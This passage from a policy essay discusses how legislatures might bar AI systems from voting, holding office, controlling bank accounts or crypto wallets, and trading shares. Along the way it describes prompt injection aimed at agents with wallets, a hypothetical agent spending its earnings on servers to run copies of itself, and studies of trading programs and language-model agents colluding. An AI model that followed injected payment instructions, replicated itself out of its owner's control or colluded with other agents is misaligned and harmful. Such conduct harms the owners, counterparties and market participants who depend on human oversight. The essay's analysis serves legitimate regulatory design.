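The amendment would also take votes from trusts that have nothing to do with AI. Fenwick Island's mayor, Natalie Magdeburger, has argued that an owner who pays the town's taxes and must obey its rules should have a say in who runs it. A state that agreed could let trusts keep their votes but require a human trustee to choose the candidate, though it would be hard to check that the trustee had made the choice.

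### AI candidates and officials

In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter may run and that a chatbot is not one. Miller stayed on the ballot as the human candidate and won about 3 per cent of the vote in the August primary. OpenAI, whose technology VIC used, said it had acted against the chatbot under its rules on political campaigning.

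The businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion at the July 2024 British general election with an avatar called AI Steve, which talked to voters and collected their policy ideas. He finished last, with 179 votes. Because Endacott would have taken the seat himself, a rule that candidates must be human would not have stopped his campaign.

Albania's government went further by calling an AI system, Diella, a minister. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's online services portal. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would handle public procurement, an area prone to corruption. Formally, two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions.

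The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. Using AI cannot create or transfer a public power, so the official who holds that power remains responsible. Two judges dissented. They thought a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

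*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), an Albanian news report, quotes the court majority's view that the eligibility rules for ministers do not apply to Diella because it is a program. Under that reasoning, a government could obey a law requiring human ministers and still present software to the public as a minister. A ban should therefore cover official titles as well as the offices themselves. It should also state who may sue, because the court held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring part of their case.

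The people who run Diella matter more than its title, because they could be bribed even if the AI could not. Rama had promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports that in December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest, accusing them of steering contracts to favoured companies. The allegations are unproven. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports a separate lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses. She is asking a court to suspend Diella, arguing that she agreed only to the portal assistant.

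### Votes that people hand to an AI

A voter can also let an AI choose for her. César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, has proposed giving each citizen a software "twin" that would learn her views and vote on legislation in her place. No public election allows this, but anyone can ask a chatbot whom to vote for. The Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots before the October 2025 election and found that they steered users towards two parties far too often, whatever views the users expressed.

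If 100,000 people follow the same chatbot's voting advice, they still cast one vote each, so nobody's vote is diluted. The danger is that one developer could influence all of them. A ban on following an AI's advice would be impossible to enforce while ballots are secret, and in the United States it would probably violate freedom of speech.

The law can deal with payment for votes more easily. Karsnitz cites a Delaware ruling that an election is not "free and equal" when some voters receive money or anything else of value for their votes. Ordinary rules against buying votes should cover a firm that gives discounts to customers who let its agent complete their postal ballots. A drafter should also protect disabled voters who use software to read or mark a ballot, since the choice is still theirs.

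The ban should be limited to "public elections" so that it doesn't cover shareholder votes. Those votes normally come with shares, so 10,000 copies of an agent that together manage a million shares have no more votes than one copy managing them all. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using outside proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings, and turned to an in-house AI platform for its American votes. Under US rules, an investment adviser that votes for clients must vote in the clients' interest, whatever software it uses. If many fund managers relied on one model, they might all make the same mistake, but that is a matter for financial regulators.

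### Wording for three bans

A narrow ban covers only the ballot:

> Only a human being may register to vote or vote in a public election in this state, including a municipal election. A voter may vote only on his or her own behalf. No legal status that another law gives an AI system includes the right to vote. Any registered voter may sue to enforce this section.

The phrase "on his or her own behalf" stops companies and trusts from voting through a power of attorney. A state that wanted to keep entity voting would have to replace the phrase with a rule that a human decides how each entity votes.

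A middle ban adds public office:

> Only a human being may stand for, be appointed to or hold a public office. No public body may give an AI system the title of a public office. A public body may use an AI system for advice or clerical work, but the official whose power it uses remains responsible for the result and must be able to suspend the system.

The last sentence follows the Albanian court, which wanted human oversight and a way to suspend a system if somebody might have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The exception for clerical work is necessary because governments already automate routine acts, and a rule that a human must perform every official act would stop software from issuing a simple certificate. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet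 për vendim* reports that Albania's government says 36,000 documents carry Diella's digital seal.

A wide ban adds money:

> No AI system may give money to a candidate or party, or pay for election advertising or lobbying, on its own account. A company may make such a payment only if a named human has approved its amount and purpose. The company must report that person's name to the state's campaign finance regulator.

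| Version | What it stops | What it leaves open | Who enforces it | Free-speech risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AI voters, and votes for companies and trusts | AI officials, political spending, and advice to voters | Election officials at registration, and any voter in court | Very low |
| Middle | Also AI candidates, appointees and official titles | Human officials who always follow an AI | Election officials for candidates; courts for appointments and titles | Low, unless officials use it to punish campaign promises |
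| Wide | Also spending by an AI, and company spending that no human approved | Humans who approve whatever an AI suggests | Also the campaign finance regulator | High for a flat ban on company spending; lower for approval and disclosure |

Under the middle ban, Miller could still run for mayor and promise to do whatever VIC recommended. A state that punished him for making that promise would probably lose in court. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the US Supreme Court protected a candidate who had promised voters he would take a lower salary if elected. Voters can reject a candidate like Miller, as they did in Cheyenne.

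The wide ban faces the most serious free-speech challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not ban companies from spending independently on elections, but it upheld disclosure rules. The requirement to report a named human is therefore safer than a ban on spending by AI-run companies. An opponent could still challenge the approval rule as a condition on the company's speech.

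To defend a ban on an AI spending its own money on elections, a state could cite *Bluman v. FEC*, in which a federal court upheld a ban on election spending by most foreign nationals because they are not part of the political community that governs itself. An opponent would reply that *Citizens United* also protects the public's interest in hearing a message, whoever pays for it. Courts have not decided which argument applies to AI.

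A state that mainly fears AI voters should pass only the narrow ban. That ban closes a gap that the Fenwick Island case exposed, and it doesn't depend on how the courts resolve the argument over spending. The middle ban is worth adding if its responsibility clause is strong, because officials are more likely to use an AI to avoid responsibility than to be replaced by one.

### The case for letting AI vote

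AI Frontiers suggests that voting could teach AI agents civic norms, which might happen in at least two ways. Elections recur, so an agent that lost one could try to win the next, which would give it a peaceful way to pursue its goals. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that repeated trade can be worth more than a fight. The agent might also pick up civic habits through practice, as some people do.

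The first mechanism requires AI votes to have some chance of changing the result. Under a 5 per cent cap they rarely would, which would protect human voters in most elections but leave an agent with little to gain by waiting for the next election. Raising the cap would give the agent more reason to remain peaceful, but it would weaken the protection for human voters.

The second mechanism probably doesn't require real votes. Casting a ballot does not change a model's weights, so the agent would learn from it only if it kept a memory of the election or its developer used the record in training. A developer could get the same record from a mock election. Researchers could test the idea by comparing agents that had taken part in mock elections with agents that had only read about them, to see which obeyed an inconvenient rule when they thought nobody was checking.

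AI Frontiers concedes the objection that AIs can be copied. Even if the law addressed this by allowing each developer only one AI voter, the developer would still control the vote, because it chooses the model's training data and instructions and could replace the model a week before the election.

A firm has more control over an AI agent it runs than parents, employers or churches have over human voters, whom nobody disqualifies for being influenced. The firm could rewrite the agent's preferences overnight, erase its memory of the change, and read its records to find out how it voted. An employer has no such power over an employee's mind, and the secret ballot hides her vote.

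Before lifting the ban, the state would need a way to count AI voters that nobody could manipulate by making copies. It would also need evidence that an AI's vote was its own, such as a record of voting against its developer's interests despite the developer's attempts to change its mind. Guaranteeing an independent vote conflicts with safety, because the law would have to limit the developer's power to retrain the AI, at least before an election, and the developer might urgently need to retrain it to correct a dangerous fault. The ban should stay until somebody finds a way to protect the vote without weakening the developer's ability to correct the AI.

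The AI would also need a claim to a vote. Kerri Evelyn Harris, who sponsored Delaware's amendment, argues that governments derive their legitimacy from the consent of human beings, according to Delaware House Democrats' *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen the Democratic Process in the First State* (2026). On that view, no test result could justify lifting the ban. Someone who thinks consent matters because laws affect the interests of those who live under them might accept an AI voter if there were good evidence that the AI had interests of its own. Being useful to its owner would not give the AI a claim, since the owner already has a vote.

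A constitutional ban like Delaware's would be slow to repeal because two successive legislatures would have to agree. That is a serious objection to permanent bans on other kinds of legal status, but a weaker one here, because a mistaken ban would still be easier to undo than a mistaken grant of the vote. A legislature worried about injustice to future AI systems could require a public review every ten years and keep the ban in force until two successive legislatures voted to lift it.

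## Drafting a ban on AI bank accounts

The ban on "AI access to bank accounts" that AI Frontiers suggests could cover four arrangements. An AI could own an account, so that the bank owes the balance to the AI. It could be an authorised signatory, whose orders the owner has told the bank to accept. It could give payment instructions through somebody else's login, perhaps without the bank's knowledge. Or it could hold the private key to a crypto wallet, a secret number that lets anyone who has it move the money.

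An AI can't own an account or become a signatory unless a bank agrees, but it needs only a password to give payment instructions. It needs only the key to spend crypto-assets, because the network processes any transfer signed with the right key, regardless of who legally owns the assets. A ban on ownership alone would therefore leave an AI able to spend.

### Why an AI cannot open an account in its own name

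The federal rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires American banks to collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The bank must then check enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is.

The definition of "customer" is a bigger obstacle for an AI than the lack of a birth date. FindLaw's *Definitions* defines a customer as either a person that opens an account or an individual who opens one for somebody else, such as a minor or "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". AI systems are not legal persons, so if a woman opens an account for her AI agent, she is the customer and the bank checks her identity rather than the agent's.

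This barrier could disappear if a state gave AI a new legal status. The federal definition of "person", also in the eCFR, ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An AI with company-type status would probably count as a person, and one with a loosely worded liability-only status might. An AI that did would need an address and a taxpayer number but no date of birth.

An AI with legal status might also avoid the rule that puts a human name on a company's account. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires a company to name each individual who owns 25 per cent or more of it, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The rule covers companies and other entities created by filing a public document with a state office, along with general partnerships and their foreign equivalents. It would not cover an AI that received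 its status automatically by statute, without any filing. The AI could then be a bank customer with no human on record behind it. A state can prevent this by specifying that the status includes no right to open an account. If the state wants AI persons to have accounts, it should make them register first, so that the federal rule applies.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, works in much the same way. A bank must identify its customer and, if the customer is a company, the humans who own at least 25 per cent of it or control it by other means. If there are no such people, the bank must record the company's senior managers. The regulation also forbids crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts, but it does not ban wallets that people run for themselves.

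### Spending through a company

None of these rules stops an AI from spending a company's money. Suppose a programmer sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and lets an AI agent sell small software tools through it. She names herself as the owner and controller, shows the bank her driving licence, and gives the agent access to the account. She has complied with the identification rules. The bank has to look into the account's signatories only if it cannot verify the company in other ways.

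The rules are also weak against someone who lends her name to an AI's business for a fee. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, says a company must identify its real owners and not "nominees" or "straw men". The person it names as controller should be a senior official responsible for how the company is run. But the bank may rely on what the company tells it unless it has reason to doubt the information, and it may accept a photocopy of an identity document. If five people each own a fifth of the company, the bank has to learn only the controller's name. Since February 2026, banks have also been able to skip the check when an existing company customer opens another account, unless something casts doubt on the earlier information or their own risk procedures require the check.

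Delaware's proposed AI-run company would fit the rule badly, because its manager is software and the rule requires an individual. The company would have to name a human anyway, perhaps an officer of the business that owns it, who might know little about what the software does each day.

Meow, a financial technology company that works with partner banks, lets AI agents open and run business accounts. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), written by an investor in Meow, describes an agent that opened a business account after a single prompt. A human had to approve the verification documents, and the human or company remains the legal account holder. In *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, published on Meow's own site, Crawford (2026) writes that agents cannot move money on their own by default. The customer decides whether to allow wire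 transfers and sets daily and per-payment limits, for which Meow states no maximum. Archetype reports that a customer can also choose to give the agent full autonomy.

In May, Meow announced that agents could also form companies, so that each agent could have its own LLC, account and card (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business Bank*). Arvanaghi presents this as a way to keep the books clean and contain the damage if a project goes wrong. It does limit the owner's losses, but a victim might find that the company that harmed him has almost nothing in its account, as happened when the freight broker split its business into ten.

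An agent called Manfred shows how easily such arrangements can look like ownership. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that Manfred obtained a taxpayer number for a business and opened an insured bank account. The article relies partly on a statement by ClawBank, the company behind the agent. But the account was in an LLC's name, and if the bank followed the federal rules, somebody also had to name a human controller.

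### How agents pay in 2026

Agents that shop for consumers mostly use their owners' money. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme in which an agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set limits. Google followed in September 2025 with its Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a digital "mandate" recording what the agent may buy. The mandate gives the merchant and the card issuer evidence of the user's instructions. All three schemes define an agent's authority to spend without changing who owns the money.

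Few people seem ready to let AI agents handle a whole purchase. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) cites a survey in which half of Americans said they had bought something with AI's help, but only 24 per cent of consumers would let an agent both shop and pay.

Some agents skip these systems and log in to a bank with the customer's password. This became a dispute when Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup do not let outside agents move money in customers' accounts, though customers can still share balances and other data. Schwab's chief executive said his firm was blocking 10 to 20 such attempts a week. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's own risk, and its terms treat every payment by an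 agent as authorised by the customer.

Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. The banks have a commercial motive as well as a safety one, because agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. A report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimated that paying 3 per cent on such deposits would cost three large banks $47 billion a year. Their security argument is still sound. A bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer, so there is no separate record of what the agent did. For the same reason, banks would find it hard to obey a law requiring them to refuse all instructions from AI.

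With a crypto wallet, an agent can hold money without a bank. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, White relays a report that the crypto exchange Coinbase had released a tool that gives any agent a wallet for holding funds, trading and sending payments. White, a critic of the industry, jokingly instructs agents to transfer everything to her. Her joke is based on a real attack called prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in text that an agent will read. An agent with sole control of a wallet could lose all its money this way before anyone noticed.

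The nearest thing to an agent with its own funds may be a borrower at a company called Bank of Bots. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports the company's claim that an agent applied for a loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money in USDC, a stablecoin (a crypto-asset designed to keep the value of a dollar). According to the company, the agent's human operator had passed an identity check but took no part in the signing or the transfer. This kind of wallet can have several keys, so whether the agent really controls the money depends on whether the operator also has one.

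An owner who puts $500 in an AI agent's wallet caps its spending at $500 plus whatever it earns. A lender that offers the agent credit raises that cap, perhaps without asking the owner. Any legal limit on an agent's spending should therefore cover borrowed money.

Bank identification rules would not apply to a wallet that the agent runs itself, because no bank is involved. The rules define an account as "a formal banking relationship", according to the FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators.

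### Three designs and one agent

Suppose the programmer's agent has earned $50,000 and tries to spend it all on renting servers to run more copies of itself. In one version, the money is in the LLC's bank account. In the other, customers paid in USDC, the money is in a wallet that only the agent has the key to, and the programmer has died.

The simplest design bans ownership:

> No AI system may own money, a financial account or a crypto-asset. Any such asset that an AI system acquires belongs to the person who deployed it. This section does not affect a fund that the law reserves for paying victims.

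The ban has no effect on the bank account, because the LLC already owns the $50,000 and the agent can send it to the server company. In the wallet case, the ban makes clear that the money belongs to the programmer's estate, which helps her heirs, her creditors and anyone the agent has harmed. But the agent still has the key and can pay for the servers before any of them finds out. Missouri's proposed clause on financial accounts is broader, because it also covers control and, according to the Missouri House of Representatives, "digital assets", but somebody would still have to take the key from the agent.

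A second design allows an AI to control money only if a human is responsible for it:

> No one may let an AI system make payments from an account or crypto wallet unless a named human being has approved each payee and a monthly limit on payments to that payee. That human being must be able to stop all payments at once. Every payment the system makes binds the owner of the money. This section does not apply if all of the owner's AI systems together pay less than $1,000 a month.

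Requiring approval for each new payee is more practical than requiring it for every payment. A freight broker could approve a port once, with a monthly maximum, and its agents could then pay thousands of fees without further approval. The programmer's agent could not lawfully pay a new server company until she approved it. With controls like Meow's, the payment would wait for her answer. A rule that only let her watch the account would be much weaker, because the agent could send the whole $50,000 while she slept.

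She might approve the servers without thinking about it, especially if the agent has been making her money. The law can't make her careful, but it can ensure that a particular person made the decision and can't later blame the agent for it. Wells Fargo's terms and Chase's new terms, which start in January 2027, have part of this effect, but only between the customer and the bank. They don't protect a supplier whom the agent has defrauded, and they don't require the customer to supervise anything.

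The power to stop payments also has to work in practice. National Law Review advises banks to be ready to replace a customer's login details when she withdraws an agent's access. Otherwise, the agent could keep using the old password after she had told the bank to stop it.

In the wallet case, the second design makes it unlawful to set up a wallet that only an AI can use. An owner could comply by requiring a human's second signature. The ban works by discouraging people from creating AI-only wallets, because once the programmer has died, there is nobody to punish and the agent can still spend.

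The third design requires a licence:

> An AI system may make payments only from an account that a licensed provider has registered for this purpose. The register must show the owner, a responsible human and the AI system. The regulator sets spending limits, which apply to the combined spending of all accounts under common control. A provider must freeze an account when the regulator orders it to. The order lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it. Registration gives the AI system no rights.

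With a limit of $1,000 a day, the agent would need 50 days to spend its $50,000. If the regulator froze the account after ten days, $40,000 would be left to pay any victims. The words "under common control" matter because ten accounts with separate limits would let the agent spend everything in five days. Federal rules against "structuring" offer useful language. The definition in the eCFR covers people who break up cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement, whether alone or with others, and at one bank or several. A drafter could extend this to electronic payments split to avoid a cap.

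Caps slow spending but do not limit the total, so an agent that earned $1,000 a day could rent servers indefinitely. A single cap would also be far too low for a large freight broker, so the regulator would need several classes of licence and staff to assign them. In the wallet case, the cap and the freeze work only if a licensed provider can block transfers, so neither would work on an agent with sole control of an unregistered wallet.

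| Design | $50,000 in the LLC's account | $50,000 in a wallet only the agent can use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ownership | The agent can spend it all | The programmer's estate owns it, but the agent can still spend it | Very low |
| Ban on control without a responsible human | The agent must wait for her to approve the server company | Setting up the wallet was unlawful, but the agent can still spend the money | Owners must approve payees and may do so carelessly |
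| Licensed accounts | The agent can spend $1,000 a day until the regulator freezes the account | The wallet is unlawful, and a freeze needs help from somebody else | A regulator, a register and limits for each kind of business |

The second design, combined with the sentence in the first that gives the money to the deployer, is the best basis for a state law. Unlike the other two, it requires a human decision before the payment, and it needs no new agency. It also places the duty on the person who lets the AI pay rather than on the bank, which often can't tell who is typing. This reduces the risk of a conflict with federal banking law.

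Licensing may make more sense later, when there are reliable ways to identify agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agent identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, said in July that the regulator would need greater powers, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), but in October the FCA told a parliamentary committee that it was not asking for more yet. In the United States, federal regulators are reconsidering a rule on how customers share bank data with outside companies. National Law Review expects the outcome to influence whether banks give agents an official channel with their own permissions, which a licensing system could then use.

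### If the money leaves the banks

The main objection to all three designs is that they could push money from banks, which monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, into wallets that nobody monitors. An owner who doesn't want to approve payees could ask customers to pay in stablecoins. The six banks in PYMNTS's report warn that some providers of agent services might favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. The banks have an interest in saying this because they compete with those providers, but the incentive they describe is real.

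No one knows how much money would move. In October 2026, some large banks shut out agents on their own, without any change in the law. Researchers could use this to estimate the effect by comparing how much agents used stablecoins before and after the restrictions, and by checking whether customers of Wells Fargo, which still allows agents, behaved differently.

The second part of the objection is that an AI barred from owning money cannot pay a fine. At present this loss is small, because the deterrent effect of such fines is untested and a court can still fine the human or company that owns the money. Displacement would do more to prevent victims from collecting compensation than to weaken deterrence. If $50,000 moves from an LLC's bank account to a wallet that only an AI agent can open, a court can no longer collect it by sending an order to the bank.

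Both objections are stronger against a broader ban. If a law banned all AI access to bank accounts, even an honest freight broker would have a reason to use wallets. Under the second design, the broker can keep its bank account by naming a human and approving the port. Only owners who want no human to answer for their agents have to leave the banks, and they would still be breaking the law if they used a wallet.

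Leaving the banks is also hard, because most customers and suppliers still use ordinary money. If the agent's customers pay by card, the money first reaches somebody's account. To turn it into stablecoins, the agent needs an exchange, which has to identify its customer. A stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze the coins at a particular address, and under the GENIUS Act of 2025, American issuers must be technically able to do so when the law requires it. If the issuer of USDC froze the dead programmer's wallet, the agent would still have its key but could not spend the $50,000.

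That reply is strong for stablecoins but weaker for other crypto-assets. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, and Bank of Bots already offers agents Bitcoin wallets. An agent that expected a freeze could exchange its USDC for bitcoin within minutes. It could also receive and spend money without a bank if its customers paid in crypto and the server company accepted it. Even with stablecoins, an issuer cannot freeze a wallet on these grounds until somebody works out that an AI controls it.

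When an agent wants computing power, it is therefore better to regulate the server company than the wallet, because the company has premises, staff and usually a bank account. A legislature could require any company that rents out more than, say, $10,000 of computing power a month to one customer to identify a human or a registered company as that customer, whatever currency it accepts. The programmer's agent would then have to find a person willing to be named as the customer, or split the order among many small suppliers, which would take longer and leave more records.

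## Drafting a ban on AI stock trading

Computers already choose the price, size or timing of most professional orders on the stock market. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. A state ban on AI "access" to the stock market, which AI Frontiers suggests, could stop a pension fund from selling shares in the normal way if the law defined AI loosely.

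The EU's legal definition of algorithmic trading is too wide for a ban. It covers any trade in which software automatically sets some feature of the order, other than where to send it. According to ESMA, a trade in which software chose the price still counts even if a human approved it. That breadth suits a safety rule, because any of this software can malfunction. The drafter of a ban can narrow its scope by asking what the software decides and who owns the money.

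### Execution, discretion and ownership

Suppose a pension fund decides to sell 400,000 shares in a steelmaker. It gives the order to software that sells them in small batches over an afternoon, so that the sale doesn't push the price down too far. This is called execution, because the software carries out a trade that a human chose.

In discretionary trading, the software also chooses what to buy and sell for an account owned by a human or an organisation. Hedge funds have used such software for years, and private investors have now started to. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes Colin Edsman, an investor whose three AI agents scan the market, check his positions and write his weekly report. The American head of the trading platform Moomoo expects agents to account for about 20 per cent of its trading volume by the end of 2026.

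In ownerless trading, no human or organisation owns the account. This is rare, because brokers, like banks, have to identify their customers. The most likely case is a crypto wallet that an AI agent still controls after the owner has died. Delaware's proposed AI-run company would not count, because the company would own the shares and would have an owner of its own.

A ban based on legal status applies only to ownerless trading. If the law bars AIs from owning shares, the pension fund and Edsman can keep trading as before, because their software never owned any.

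### The failures of 2010 and 2012

The two best-known accidents in automated trading both involved the execution of trades. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. A joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) focused on a fund company that had decided to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth $4.1 billion.

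The company's software was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the software sold faster as the price fell. A five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the decline. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their pre-crash levels.

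The software was not the only cause. Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. American prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital updated its order-routing software but missed one of its eight servers. Old code on that server did not detect when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

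A ban on discretionary or ownerless trading would not have prevented either accident. A price limit would have slowed the fund company's selling, and a limit on total exposure would have stopped Knight. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady pace, a $500 million limit would have halted its trading after about three and a half minutes.

### How the existing controls work

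The SEC had proposed such limits before the 2010 crash and adopted them that November as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, and to the orders they send for customers.

Suppose a customer's AI agent has a credit limit of $5 million and tries to buy $8 million of shares. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the order has to pass several checks:

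1. The broker's system adds up the customer's orders and rejects any that would exceed the credit limit. The $8 million order fails here.
2. If the agent tries smaller orders, the system looks for unreasonable prices or sizes and for signs of duplicates, both in single orders and over short periods.
3. The system blocks orders from people or accounts that the broker has not approved, and orders for securities that the customer may not trade.
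4. The broker's surveillance staff receive an immediate report of each completed trade.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, so an AI agent cannot raise its own limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. These requirements apply whether a human or an AI chose the trade.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, in the first case brought under the rule. Passing the rule was not enough, because somebody also had to check that Knight's limits worked.

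The EU's main provision on algorithmic trading is Article 17 of MiFID II, its law on investment services. A firm must tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm, and the regulator may demand a description of its strategies and limits. A firm that lets clients trade through its systems must also ensure that those clients obey the rules.

A technical standard called RTS 6 supplies the details. Its opening chapters, *General Organisational Requirements*, require a person chosen by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it. The firm must cap the price, value and number of its orders. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the system must shut down until a member of staff restarts it. That limit could have stopped Knight's server. The firm must also have a kill switch that cancels all its unfilled orders at once, and it must know which algorithm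 sent each order.

A kill switch stops new trades but leaves existing positions open. If an agent has already bought $100 million of shares, its owner is still exposed to a fall in their price, and selling them all immediately could push the price down. RTS 6 therefore also requires a plan for managing positions after a shutdown.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only give a warning. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered figures that created a $444 billion order. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader overrode the warnings on the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. The sales caused European share prices to fall sharply. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented this, because a human had approved the order.

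Under ESMA's guidance, retraining a machine-learning system counts as a material change that requires new tests, and firms should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large one. A firm that rents its algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for it and must be able to switch it off without that company's consent.

This system is harder to apply to private investors' agents. Article 17 applies to investment firms, and Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* reports that no Swedish supervisor is responsible for agents that savers build themselves. A saver's broker may still check her orders, but mainly to protect itself and the market. If her agent puts all her savings into one company's shares, the broker has no credit grounds for refusing the order, because she has the money to pay for it.

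### Collusion without an agreement

Limits on individual orders would not detect traders who cooperate by trading less. Suppose two hedge funds learn that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the funds do | Rise in price | First fund's profit | Second fund's profit |
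|---|---|---|---|
| Compete, buying 4,000 each | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Hold back, buying 3,000 each | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| First buys 4,500 while second holds back | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both funds earn more if they both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy extra shares while the other holds back. If neither does, the investors who sell to them receive $2 a share less than they would under competition. The price is also a poorer guide to what the share is worth.

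Three finance professors, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), tested whether trading software would learn by itself to hold back from competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, they built a mathematical model of a market in which some speculators have private information, then replaced these speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. Each program scores every order it could place in each situation, and raises the score when an order makes money. The programs earned more than competition would have allowed, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

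Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. One occurs when there is little random trading and many investors trade without regard to information. The programs then learn to punish each other for trading too much. If the price moves further than it would if every program were holding back, a program takes this as a sign that another has bought too much and trades aggressively in response. The lower profits that followed would then outweigh the extra $2,250 in the example.

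Under other conditions, the cause is a fault in learning. A program tries a large order, loses money because of random trading, and rates that order so low that it rarely tries it again. Because the programs all learn in the same way, they all become too cautious. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of the field, calls this "artificial stupidity" and reports that it persists even in efficient markets.

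Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, so it may not apply to either mechanism. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers deny that there was any agreement or intent. He is right that a court would not call anything in the simulation a conspiracy, but the sellers in the example lose $2 a share whether or not the funds agreed to hold back. A better reason for caution is that these were simple programs in a simulated market that changed far less than a real one.

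A regulator could test for the first mechanism by making one program trade aggressively for one round and watching whether the others retaliated. The test would not catch programs that had learned to be too cautious. Such caution would also be hard to ban, because a human investor may lawfully buy fewer shares than she could.

### Language models as traders

Agents like Edsman's run on language models, which may behave differently from these programs. Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, put language models into a standard laboratory market where human traders tend to create price bubbles. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's known value. Their strategies also varied less than humans' did, which could be dangerous if they all misread the same news. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* likewise warns that shared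 mistakes may disrupt a market that can absorb independent ones.

Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested collusion more directly in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Their agents acted as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers continuously post prices. The agents colluded more when they could message one another. Results also varied with the model and the pressure the researchers applied, so a regulator could not clear every trading agent by testing one.

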